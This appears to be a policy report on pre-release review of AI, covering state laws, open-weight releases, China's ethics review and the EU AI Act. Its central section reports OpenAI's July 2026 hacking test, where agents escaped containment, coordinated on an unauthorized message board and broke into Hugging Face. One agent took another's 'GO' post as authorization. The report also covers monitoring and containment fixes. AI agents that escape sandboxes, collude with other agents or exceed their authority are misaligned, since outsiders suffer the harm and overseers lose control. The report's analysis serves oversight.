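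None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. They mostly require a company to follow a document that it wrote and can rewrite. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good technical standards, and that leaving them open is arguably a strength of SB 53. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the standards, but objects to companies writing them. Gallagher argues that auditors would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

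Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an independent body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. Such a body could have settled the February dispute in advance by defining what a High rating requires. An Illinois audit in 2028 might uncover a similar dispute, but probably months after the launch. The fines are also small relative to OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

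Federal policy may weaken even these laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, but evaluators don't necessarily have the power to block a release. CAISI and the UK institute evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex before its launch and had no power to delay it.

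### Who reviews open-weight releases

GPT-5.3-Codex runs on OpenAI's computers, or at least through its accounts, so the company can monitor for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run and modify it. The developer can then no longer rely on monitoring or account bans, or recall the model, and users can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

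For these reasons, a review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for one that a company keeps on its own servers. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights is a change that can require a new review, and testers should try retraining the model as an attacker might. But this protects the public only if the company releasing a model has such a framework and follows it.

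Suppose a university lab trains a model to find flaws in software and wants to publish the weights. None of the usual reviewers has to approve the release:

- An ethics board has no human subjects to protect if the lab trained the model on public code.
- A funder may have asked about misuse, as Stanford HAI and Horizon Europe do, but many funders do not.
- A conference may flag the paper, but the lab can put the weights online before submitting it.
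- The state laws apply only above a level of computing that few, if any, universities can afford.

The lab then decides. Its members may think carefully about misuse and ask colleagues for advice, but nobody is required to check.

Companies without a framework are in much the same position if their models fall below the legal thresholds. A start-up can adapt an open-weight model for little money and publish the result. METR's list of 12 companies includes none from China, although Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish widely used open-weight models. A company missing from the list may still test its models, but METR did not count a published framework by which outsiders could judge it.

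Requiring full review of every open-weight release would be a mistake. Most of these models are small or do nothing dangerous, and open weights let independent researchers study a model without asking its maker, much as Thiel studied the LAION-5B dataset. A short test for dangerous capabilities, required only of models near a known danger level, would be much less of a burden. The case for this test is strongest in biology, where few models have documented safeguards.

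Hosting platforms are the last possible check. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its rules, but usually does so only after someone complains. By then, as with LAION-5B, other people may already have copies.

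## OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests and the review of internal experiments

A release committee starts work when a company wants to launch a model. But companies also train, test and use models they don't plan to launch, and these internal experiments can harm outsiders. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

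### The test and the damage

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that keep its public models from helping with cyberattacks. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to estimate the most its models could do, which it could not measure if they refused the tasks.

The models worked as agents, each on its own task and supposedly cut off from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attacking agents were looking for solutions to the test.

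OpenAI reported in a technical account of the incident that between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI had earlier counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents used during the attack. It found no effect on its own customers' data. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they had misjudged how OpenAI graded the test.

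Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test and tell Hugging Face until July 20.

### The warnings

The attack followed weeks of trouble with the same kind of behavior:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
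- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **July 5:** The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. OpenAI found that they had taken administrator-level control of it, opened a security incident and began closing the weaknesses it knew of.
- **July 7:** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
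- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **July 19:** Another alarm went off. OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later.

The decision to restart the test on July 7 deserved more scrutiny than the original decision to run it, because by then OpenAI had evidence that its agents could take over part of the company's network. But the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI does not appear to have said who approved the restart.

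In research on people, researchers would normally report an event like this to the ethics board that reviewed the study. The Common Rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" to the board, which can then suspend the study.

Outsiders have not been able to examine these decisions closely. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the alarm of June 27 or the repairs of July 5 and 6. Public information about those earlier days comes mostly from OpenAI.

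### Who had to approve the test

OpenAI does not appear to have documented any prior sign-off, risk assessment or stopping rule for the test in its August and November 2026 statements or in what it told outside reporters.

Its release committee, the Safety Advisory Group, would probably not have had to consider the test in advance. Under the OpenAI framework in force at the time, there were three ways in which the committee's rules might have applied:

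- **A launch.** OpenAI's first statement called the research model "pre-release", but a week later the company said it had never intended to release it.
- **A Critical rating.** This would have required safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet given the rating to any model.
- **Large-scale internal use.** The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this rule. Not For Private Gain stresses that the framework covers internally deployed models. But running a model through a test in a closed environment is not obviously deployment.

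The release process also relies on test results to judge how dangerous a model is. This works if the only danger comes from releasing the model, but here the test itself caused the harm.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has wider powers. Under the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025, the committee oversees safety in both the development and release of models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any role before the Hugging Face attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

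### What a reviewer might have asked

An outside reviewer might well have approved the test in the spring. OpenAI had checked the closed environment, which gave the models no direct internet access, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A committee would have been very unlikely to find those flaws by reading a plan, but it could have asked about several things that were visible beforehand.

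The most useful question for a reviewer to ask would have been which safeguards had to be off. Filters that block hacking would have spoiled the measurement, but monitoring could have stayed on, because a program that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not stop the model from solving its task. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents in this way, but not these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind, but even a few hours' warning would have been valuable.

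A reviewer could also have asked what the agents would do when they got stuck. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to go out of bounds the longer they worked, and it had let some of them work far longer than its public products allow. Removing the unsolved tasks, or limiting the time spent on them, might have reduced the danger with little effect on the results. But a sudden jump in ability would also show up on tasks that no model had solved before.

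When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in public products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. This suggests that much of the danger came from the test conditions, but it does not show that OpenAI could have measured its models' full ability with that product setup.

### What OpenAI changed

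Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, in addition to its two-week training pause. The changes since then are partly prior review and partly monitoring, which can catch an experiment only after it has gone wrong.

| Change in 2026 | Kind of control |
|---|---|
| July–August: OpenAI decided separately for each halted research workload whether it could safely resume | Prior review |
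| From July: OpenAI briefs the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls | Oversight after the fact |
| August: Automated monitors cover all tool-using training and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack | Monitoring |
| August: OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | Response to incidents, with prior review of restarts |
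| September: Guidelines call for a written safety case before a frontier training run starts or continues | Prior review |
| November: OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before employees use it outside research, and another before public release | Prior review |
| November: OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt | Containment |

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on June 27 and the alarm had counted as serious, the default would have been to pause the test. Instead, the staff on call needed a reason to stop it.

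There is some evidence that the system works, though it did not keep a research model off the internet. This time, monitors caught the model using a configuration error to get limited access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The September guidelines resemble an ethics board more closely than anything else OpenAI has announced. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

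1. The team responsible for a training run writes a safety case, an argument from evidence that the run is safe enough.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

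Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee must be able to see the safety case. OpenAI must also have a plan ready for pausing affected runs if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could undermine the safety case. The company said it was still putting these practices in place.

This would be binding prior review, and the dissent report is a good idea that university boards could copy. The review's weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has an interest in finishing the run. The guidelines are meant to offset this by making safety part of how the company evaluates the executives in charge.

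The September safety cases and the November reviews may also miss the kind of experiment that went wrong in July. The safety cases are for training runs. The reviews that OpenAI described in November happen only when a model is about to leave research, so a model can go through a hacking test before either review. OpenAI now monitors such tests and runs them behind stronger barriers, but nothing it has published clearly requires separate approval for them. The company also checks its barriers by having teams of models try to break out, and someone should approve that kind of experiment first.

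Prior review has limits inside companies too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access after the model failed in ways that the tests before its deployment had not detected, so a review based on those tests would have approved the model.

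### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's case was the most serious, but models had also got into real systems during other companies' tests. Anthropic found evidence of this after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted signs that their targets were real.

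The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an outside testing company, whose configuration error let a model under development reach the internet and hack a third party. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during tests.

Prior review would probably have helped more at Anthropic and Meta than at OpenAI. Before a test begins, a second person with a checklist can find out whether the test machine is connected to the internet. OpenAI's models had no direct connection but got online on their own, so checking the settings would not have been enough.

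California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents left their testing environments, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI had said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements could be true, because an agent can escape without doing damage. The state is seeking a court order that would require safeguards. If it wins, the court will have set conditions on a company's internal AI tests, which none of OpenAI's other outside reviewers can do.

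### How other fields approve dangerous tests

In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security analysts at IANS wrote that OpenAI's technical report left open which standards and governance structures the industry should adopt. Two older fields have working solutions to a similar problem.

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system that its owner has ordered, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The tester and the owner normally sign a document beforehand that covers:

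- **Authority.** Someone entitled to speak for the system's owner gives written permission. Without it, the same acts may be a crime under US computer law.
- **Scope.** The document lists the systems and methods that are allowed, the dates, and what is off limits.
- **Contacts.** Each side names people who can answer at any hour, confirm whether an attack is part of the test and stop it.

Permission for a security test must come from the owner of what is being tested. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two professional testers inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the sheriff argued that the state could not authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later.

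OpenAI could authorize attacks on its own test machines, but not on Hugging Face's. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking a real company was outside its task, and it held back until another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The first agent then wrote, "GO authorization arrived!", and carried on. A human tester who took a colleague's word as permission to attack a stranger's network would be in serious legal trouble.

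A penetration-testing contract is still an imperfect model, because OpenAI did not set out to test Hugging Face and could not have listed every company its agents might attack. Laboratory biosafety is a closer model, because its purpose is to keep something dangerous from escaping and harming people who never agreed to the experiment.

Long-standing guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) require institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee must approve riskier experiments before they start. It checks that the laboratory's containment level, from 1 to 4, matches the danger of the organism and that the staff are trained to handle it.

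Biologists can often look up the organism they plan to work with, but nobody knows how dangerous a new AI model is before testing it. Given that uncertainty, it is sensible to start with stronger containment and relax it later. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it applied its strictest security rules before confirming the model's Critical rating. In the July test, however, it removed safeguards from a highly capable model and relied on an environment that similar agents had already escaped.

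However, the NIH biosafety guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, so a private laboratory that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them.

### The case for fast and secret testing

Companies have good reasons to test models' hacking ability and to do it quickly. Without such tests, OpenAI would have had to guess which safeguards its models needed. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so defenders benefit from an early warning. Testing is also continuous during development, so a committee that met once a month to approve every run would either stop the work or approve everything submitted to it.

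Secrecy also has a purpose, because a company that published its test plans could teach attackers new methods or reveal unfixed flaws. After OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a piece of software, the company told the software's maker about them privately, as security researchers expect.

OpenAI could keep its hacking tests confidential and still have them reviewed by an outsider bound to secrecy. Ethics boards read confidential protocols, and penetration testers show their plans to the client without publishing them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded more broadly from the incident that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

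The people most at risk had no say in the test. Hugging Face did not know it was under way, gained nothing from it directly and had to clean up afterwards. The same was true of the people whose accounts the agents used. OpenAI also had setbacks, including delays to its research, but it had chosen to run the test and would have learned from the results.

Speed is a weaker reason to have no review at all than to avoid reviewing every run. A company could get standing approval for a type of test in a given environment, and need new approval only when something important changes, such as a much more capable model, the removal of another safeguard or a sign that agents have got out of the environment. Routine tests would go ahead without delay. Under this system, OpenAI's tests would have needed a new review by July 5 at the latest, and arguably in late May.

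KEYT reports that after the attack, more than 1,300 senior staff at large technology companies called for tools to slow the pace of AI development. Some lawmakers in Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such a switch could end an experiment that had gone wrong, but only if someone noticed the problem in time.

### Outside red-teamers

Red-team exercises often involve people from outside the company, who try to make a model do harm so that its developer can fix the problem. These testers need the company's permission and sometimes legal authorization.

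Testers invited by a company get their permission by contract. OpenAI has set rules for the assessors it began hosting in November. The rules cover what they examine, where they work, how long they must wait before publishing, and a cooling-off period related to conflicts of interest. Such contracts mostly protect the company and the independence of the results. Meta's incident suggests that they should also protect third parties, by requiring someone to check the tester's equipment before a dangerous model runs on it.

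Researchers who test a model without an invitation have less protection. Companies' terms of use usually forbid getting around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who does this to expose a flaw can lose an account or face a legal threat. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. This would give outsiders some of the protection that a penetration tester gets from a signed letter, but a company's promise covers only its own systems and cannot excuse a crime.

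In many countries, a tester who checks whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material commits an offense if it does, even with the company's permission. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers, including child-protection organizations, make such checks. The state would approve testers in advance because the tests can create the material they are meant to prevent.

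Red-teamers may also spend their days reading violent or abusive text that they have asked a model to write. The evidence on how this affects them is limited. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had 324 crowd workers attack its models in nearly 39,000 conversations. It warned them about the content, let them choose their own topics and surveyed them about how they felt. Most did not report strong negative emotions, but they could avoid topics that upset them, unlike a specialist whose job is to test a model on child abuse or suicide. WHO found distress among data workers who filter such content, which is a reason to take the risk to these specialists seriously.

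An ethics board may never consider the risk that producing attacks will harm red-teamers. Like data labelers, red-teamers are human subjects if researchers study their behavior or reactions, but not necessarily if they only produce attacks for a company to analyze. Anthropic's survey of its workers' feelings is closer to research on people than producing the attacks is, although producing the attacks is what might harm the workers. The company that ordered the test decides whether to provide warnings, limits on hours and access to counseling, unless a contract or labor law requires them.

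## China's compulsory ethics review and the European Union's research exemption

In China, a company may need an ethics committee's approval before it starts an internal AI experiment. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, exempts most research and testing until the developer releases the product.

### Which AI work China reviews

China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review took effect on December 1, 2023. Ten bodies issued them, including the science, education and industry ministries and the military's science and technology commission (official Chinese text, 2023). The measures apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies, with no exception for privately funded work.

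In the translation in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), a project needs review if it falls under any of these headings:

- research on people, including work that only uses their personal data or biological samples;
- research on laboratory animals;
- other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;
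- work for which another law or national rule requires ethics review.

China's category of other ethical risks covers much of the AI research that American ethics boards never review. For example, a team training a model on public text has no human subjects, but in China it needs approval if the model might endanger public order.

The measures define an ethical risk as one identified "from an ethical perspective", which does little to explain what counts. Researchers first assess their own work using their institution's method, and apply for review if they find that it is covered. As in Zurich, researchers who see no problem may never apply, but in China starting work without a required approval is a violation.

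Under China's measures, an institution must set up its own ethics committee if it works in a field such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures do not list these areas. Other institutions may set up a committee or use another institution's. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* overstates the rule. It says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee, leaving out the condition about sensitive areas.

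Local rules can go further. Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024) added a separate heading for the management, development, supply and use of AI.

### How a committee decides

A committee needs at least seven members. They must include technical experts, people with a background in fields such as ethics or law, both men and women, and members from outside the institution. The 2023 measures set out this procedure:

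1. The project leader submits the research plan, its funding sources, the origin of its data, an assessment of the risks and a plan for emergencies.
2. At least five members meet. They consider whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. For AI, they also check that the data handling is lawful and that the algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.
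3. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It can approve the project, require changes or refuse it, and two-thirds of the members present must agree.
4. The committee checks an approved project again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

Two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Researchers can appeal, but only to the committee that made the decision.

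This review is binding and takes place before the work begins, and it covers harm to society as well as to participants. Its main weakness is that a company's committee depends on the company for its staff, offices and budget. Under the measures, companies must protect the committee's independence, and the outside members may help, but most members can be employees.

### The second review

For seven kinds of research, the committee's approval is not enough. Four are biological or medical, such as altering the genes of human embryos. The other three cover AI:

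- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or steer "social awareness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

A provincial department or national ministry convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the committee that approved the project. The panel judges whether the committee followed the law and weighed the risks reasonably. It normally gives its opinion within 30 days, and two-thirds of all its members must agree. The committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion, enters the project in a national register and checks on it at least every six months.

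The measures list several violations, including forging documents, going beyond the approved plan and starting a listed project without both reviews. They set no fines of their own but refer to penalties in other laws, and add that offenders may face civil or criminal liability. The institution has primary responsibility for investigating violations, but a higher authority investigates if the institution or its leaders are suspects.

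### What the 2026 measures add

China has adopted the AI-specific measures it published as a draft in August 2025. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued them on March 20, 2026, with immediate effect, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced them on April 3. The new measures are a trial version, and the 2023 measures still apply to anything the new ones do not cover.

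The new measures mostly adapt the existing procedure to AI. Applicants must describe how their algorithm works, how they will test it, what products they expect to make and who will use them. Committees consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under fairness, they ask whether developers have taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation", a term Geopolitechs links to software that manages delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Under accountability, they check for logs that would let someone trace what a system did.

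Local authorities may also set up service centers that review projects for other organizations, which should help small companies that cannot staff a committee. A center is not allowed to conduct both the first and second reviews of the same project.

The list for second review now contains only the three AI activities, in almost the same words. However, Article 26 creates a large exception. AI services in China may already have to register, file with a regulator or get a permit. If that procedure includes ethical requirements, the project may not need the second review. The 2023 measures had a similar exception, but it referred to approval procedures and did not mention filing. The industry ministry's explanation of the measures (2026) presents the exception as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

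On November 30, 2026, the science ministry issued an ethics guideline for developers of intelligent robots. It repeats the need for ethics review and adds specific limits, China Central Television (2026) reports. For example, developers of companion robots should not optimize them to increase users' emotional attachment or time spent with the robot, and should assess how hard it would be for a user to end the relationship. The guideline covers design choices that an American ethics board would probably review only if the developers tested the robot on people.

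### How much review takes place

*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) provides the best available figures on compliance, from its survey of 313 Chinese institutions between May and July 2024, about six months after the first measures took effect.

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Share with an ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 100% |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% |
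| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and four of those committees had at least the required seven members. But 67 companies reported some way of monitoring ethical risks. Either many companies monitor risks without a committee, or they count very informal arrangements as monitoring.

These figures do not show how AI companies behave, because Xia and colleagues sampled institutions that had received national grants for biomedical and health research, which probably include few companies whose main business is AI. Some of the companies without a committee may not have needed one, and others may have set one up since. But biomedicine has a much longer tradition of ethics review than AI, so there is little reason to expect that AI companies did better in 2024.

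The quality of the committees also varies. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said that committees in medicine, where they have the most experience, were uneven in their ability to review research, and that members needed professional knowledge as well as ethical awareness (张, 2026, *AI与伦理*). Institutions told Xia and colleagues about inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and weak follow-up of approved projects.

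The Chinese government has been trying to build up its ethics review system. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes a trial from June 1 to November 30, 2026. Provinces each nominated one or two cities to set up committees and service centers, test the procedures and turn those that worked into technical standards. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. In August, the industry ministry said several cities were taking part (Beijing News, 2026).

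The target of three expert reviews in six months suggests that such reviews were still rare. Filing with the internet regulator, which can replace an expert review, is routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025.

No results from the pilot seem to have appeared by early December 2026. China has had a national platform for registering committees and high-risk projects since 2023, and its user manual (2023) explains how institutions enter both. But there seems to be no public count of the AI committees on it, and no published case of a committee refusing an AI project or an authority punishing a company for skipping review. Such cases may exist unpublished, since committees handle trade secrets and have little reason to publicize a refusal. For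 now, it is unclear how often companies comply with the review requirements in Chinese law.

### Ethics review and control of public opinion

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sees the AI measures partly as a means of political control. In the introduction to its translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET writes that committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

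The measures do not use that phrase, but their wording partly supports the criticism. They list public order among the things AI may put at risk, and they require a second review for models that can influence public opinion, whether or not those models deceive anyone. China's internet rules use similar language. Recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" must file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, according to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun. An ethics panel that adopts this test may therefore treat a tool for organizing a lawful protest as the same kind of risk as a tool for spreading lies.

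Chinese officials describe the purpose differently. The industry ministry's explanation mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) adds emotional dependence. In the state newspaper article *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), the expert Wei Yiming calls the measures an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of China's ethics system. None of these sources directly addresses the charge of political control.

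Both readings can be right. The Zurich experiment showed why someone outside the research team should examine a project that secretly tries to change people's minds, and the questions about fairness and privacy have no obvious political purpose. But a committee can protect the public from manipulation only if it is free to object when the state is doing the persuading. The measures require members to be independent and impartial, but also place the committees under the supervision of government departments. Without published decisions, outsiders cannot tell how committees handle conflicts between independence and supervision.

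### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its duties mostly begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, which includes the company's own use of the system for its intended purpose.

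Article 2 contains two exemptions for research:

- **Research-only systems.** The Act does not apply to systems and models that someone develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- **Work before release.** The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This covers commercial products too, but not tests in real-world conditions.

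Companies can use both exemptions. The Act does not require an ethics committee for the exempt work, but data-protection law and national rules on research still apply. Projects funded by Horizon Europe also go through that program's ethics appraisal.

The case for the European Union's research exemption is that a model on a laboratory computer has not yet harmed a customer, and that early experiments change too often for a product regulator to approve each one. The exemption also protects academic freedom by denying the state a licensing power it could use to suppress research. But the law is based on the assumption that danger begins with release, and OpenAI's July 2026 tests showed that a model can harm outsiders before then.

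### Tests in real-world conditions

A real-world test is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 lets developers test many high-risk systems this way before they meet all the requirements for sale. They must satisfy conditions that resemble an ethics board's:

- The developer submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the approval is automatic, unless national law rules this out.
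- The developer registers the test and normally runs it for no more than six months, with one possible extension of the same length.
- Participants give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.
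- The developer reports serious incidents and is liable for damage.

Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. The Act also leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require.

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, which include chatbots meant to influence how people vote but not those meant to change their views on diet. Someone testing a diet chatbot on a public forum would not need approval under Article 60. The Act's general rules would probably still require the developer to tell people they are dealing with AI, and the Act forbids manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

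It is also unclear how the two exemptions fit together. The exemption for work before release does not cover real-world tests, but the one for research-only systems has no such exception. A university that built a persuasion bot purely for a study could therefore argue that the Act does not apply, even if it tested the bot on strangers. That would leave an experiment like Zurich's to ethics committees and data-protection law.

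### The code of practice and the 2026 delay

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

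Before release, the code asks developers of these models to:

1. write a safety and security framework that defines which levels of risk they will accept;
2. assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers;
3. test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff;
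4. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold back the model or add safeguards if it is not;
5. send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

Some of this applies during development. The code calls for lighter evaluations at set points during training, and the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. But the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the market.

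The high-risk rules for systems in listed areas such as hiring were due to start on the same day, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due to start a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules until December 2027 at the latest for the listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and the member states appear to have reached a provisional agreement on those dates in May 2026. The proposal would also let makers of more kinds of regulated products run real-world tests, and it left the research exemptions in place.

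### One persuasive model under both systems

Suppose a company trains a chatbot that is very good at changing people's political opinions and how they vote. It tests the chatbot privately and has not decided whether to release it.

| Stage | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company's committee or a service center must approve the project, followed by an expert panel | The AI Act requires no approval |
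| Private tests on simulated users | The same approval covers them if they were in the plan; the committee checks at least every six months | The exemption for work before release applies |
| Tests on volunteers in a laboratory | The committee also checks recruitment and consent | The exemption probably still applies, but data-protection law and national research rules may add duties |
| Tests on users of a real forum | The plan must include them, and the committee checks consent | The company needs the authority's approval and participants' consent once the high-risk rules apply |
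| Public release | The company files with the internet regulator | High-risk rules apply once in force; a very large model also needs a risk assessment and a report to the AI Office |

Under the written rules, the Chinese company waits up to 60 days for its two decisions, or longer if either body extends its deadline. It has to explain how the model might be misused before building it, when the plan is still easy to change. The European company can train the chatbot, measure how well it persuades simulated voters and improve it without telling anyone outside the company.

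Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that public generative AI services must file if they have "public opinion attributes" or can mobilize people. If the regulator checks ethics as part of that filing, Article 26 may allow a company that plans to release the chatbot to skip the expert panel. But filing comes shortly before launch, long after training, so the company would miss the early outside review that makes the Chinese system distinctive. A company that keeps the chatbot private doesn't have to file, so it would still need the panel.

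In the European Union, the exemption for work before release covers the chatbot for as long as the company only tests it on simulated users, however persuasive it becomes. The exemption ends if the company starts using the chatbot to sway real voters, even if it keeps the chatbot private and doesn't sell it, because the company has then put the system into service.

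## How the reviews compare and which activities none of them reaches

A persuasive chatbot that needs two approvals before training in China may need none in the European Union. Requirements can differ just as much within a single country, because each kind of review was created for a different purpose.

| Reviewer | Trigger | Timing | Harms considered | Independence | Power to stop | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
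| Ethics board | A study of people or their private data | Before the study | Harm to participants | Mostly the researchers' colleagues; US boards need an outsider | Binding in the US, advisory at Zurich | Low: protocols are confidential |
| Funder | A grant application | Before the money arrives | Harm to participants and, at some funders, to society | Outside the team | Can withhold its own money | Rules often public, single reviews rarely |
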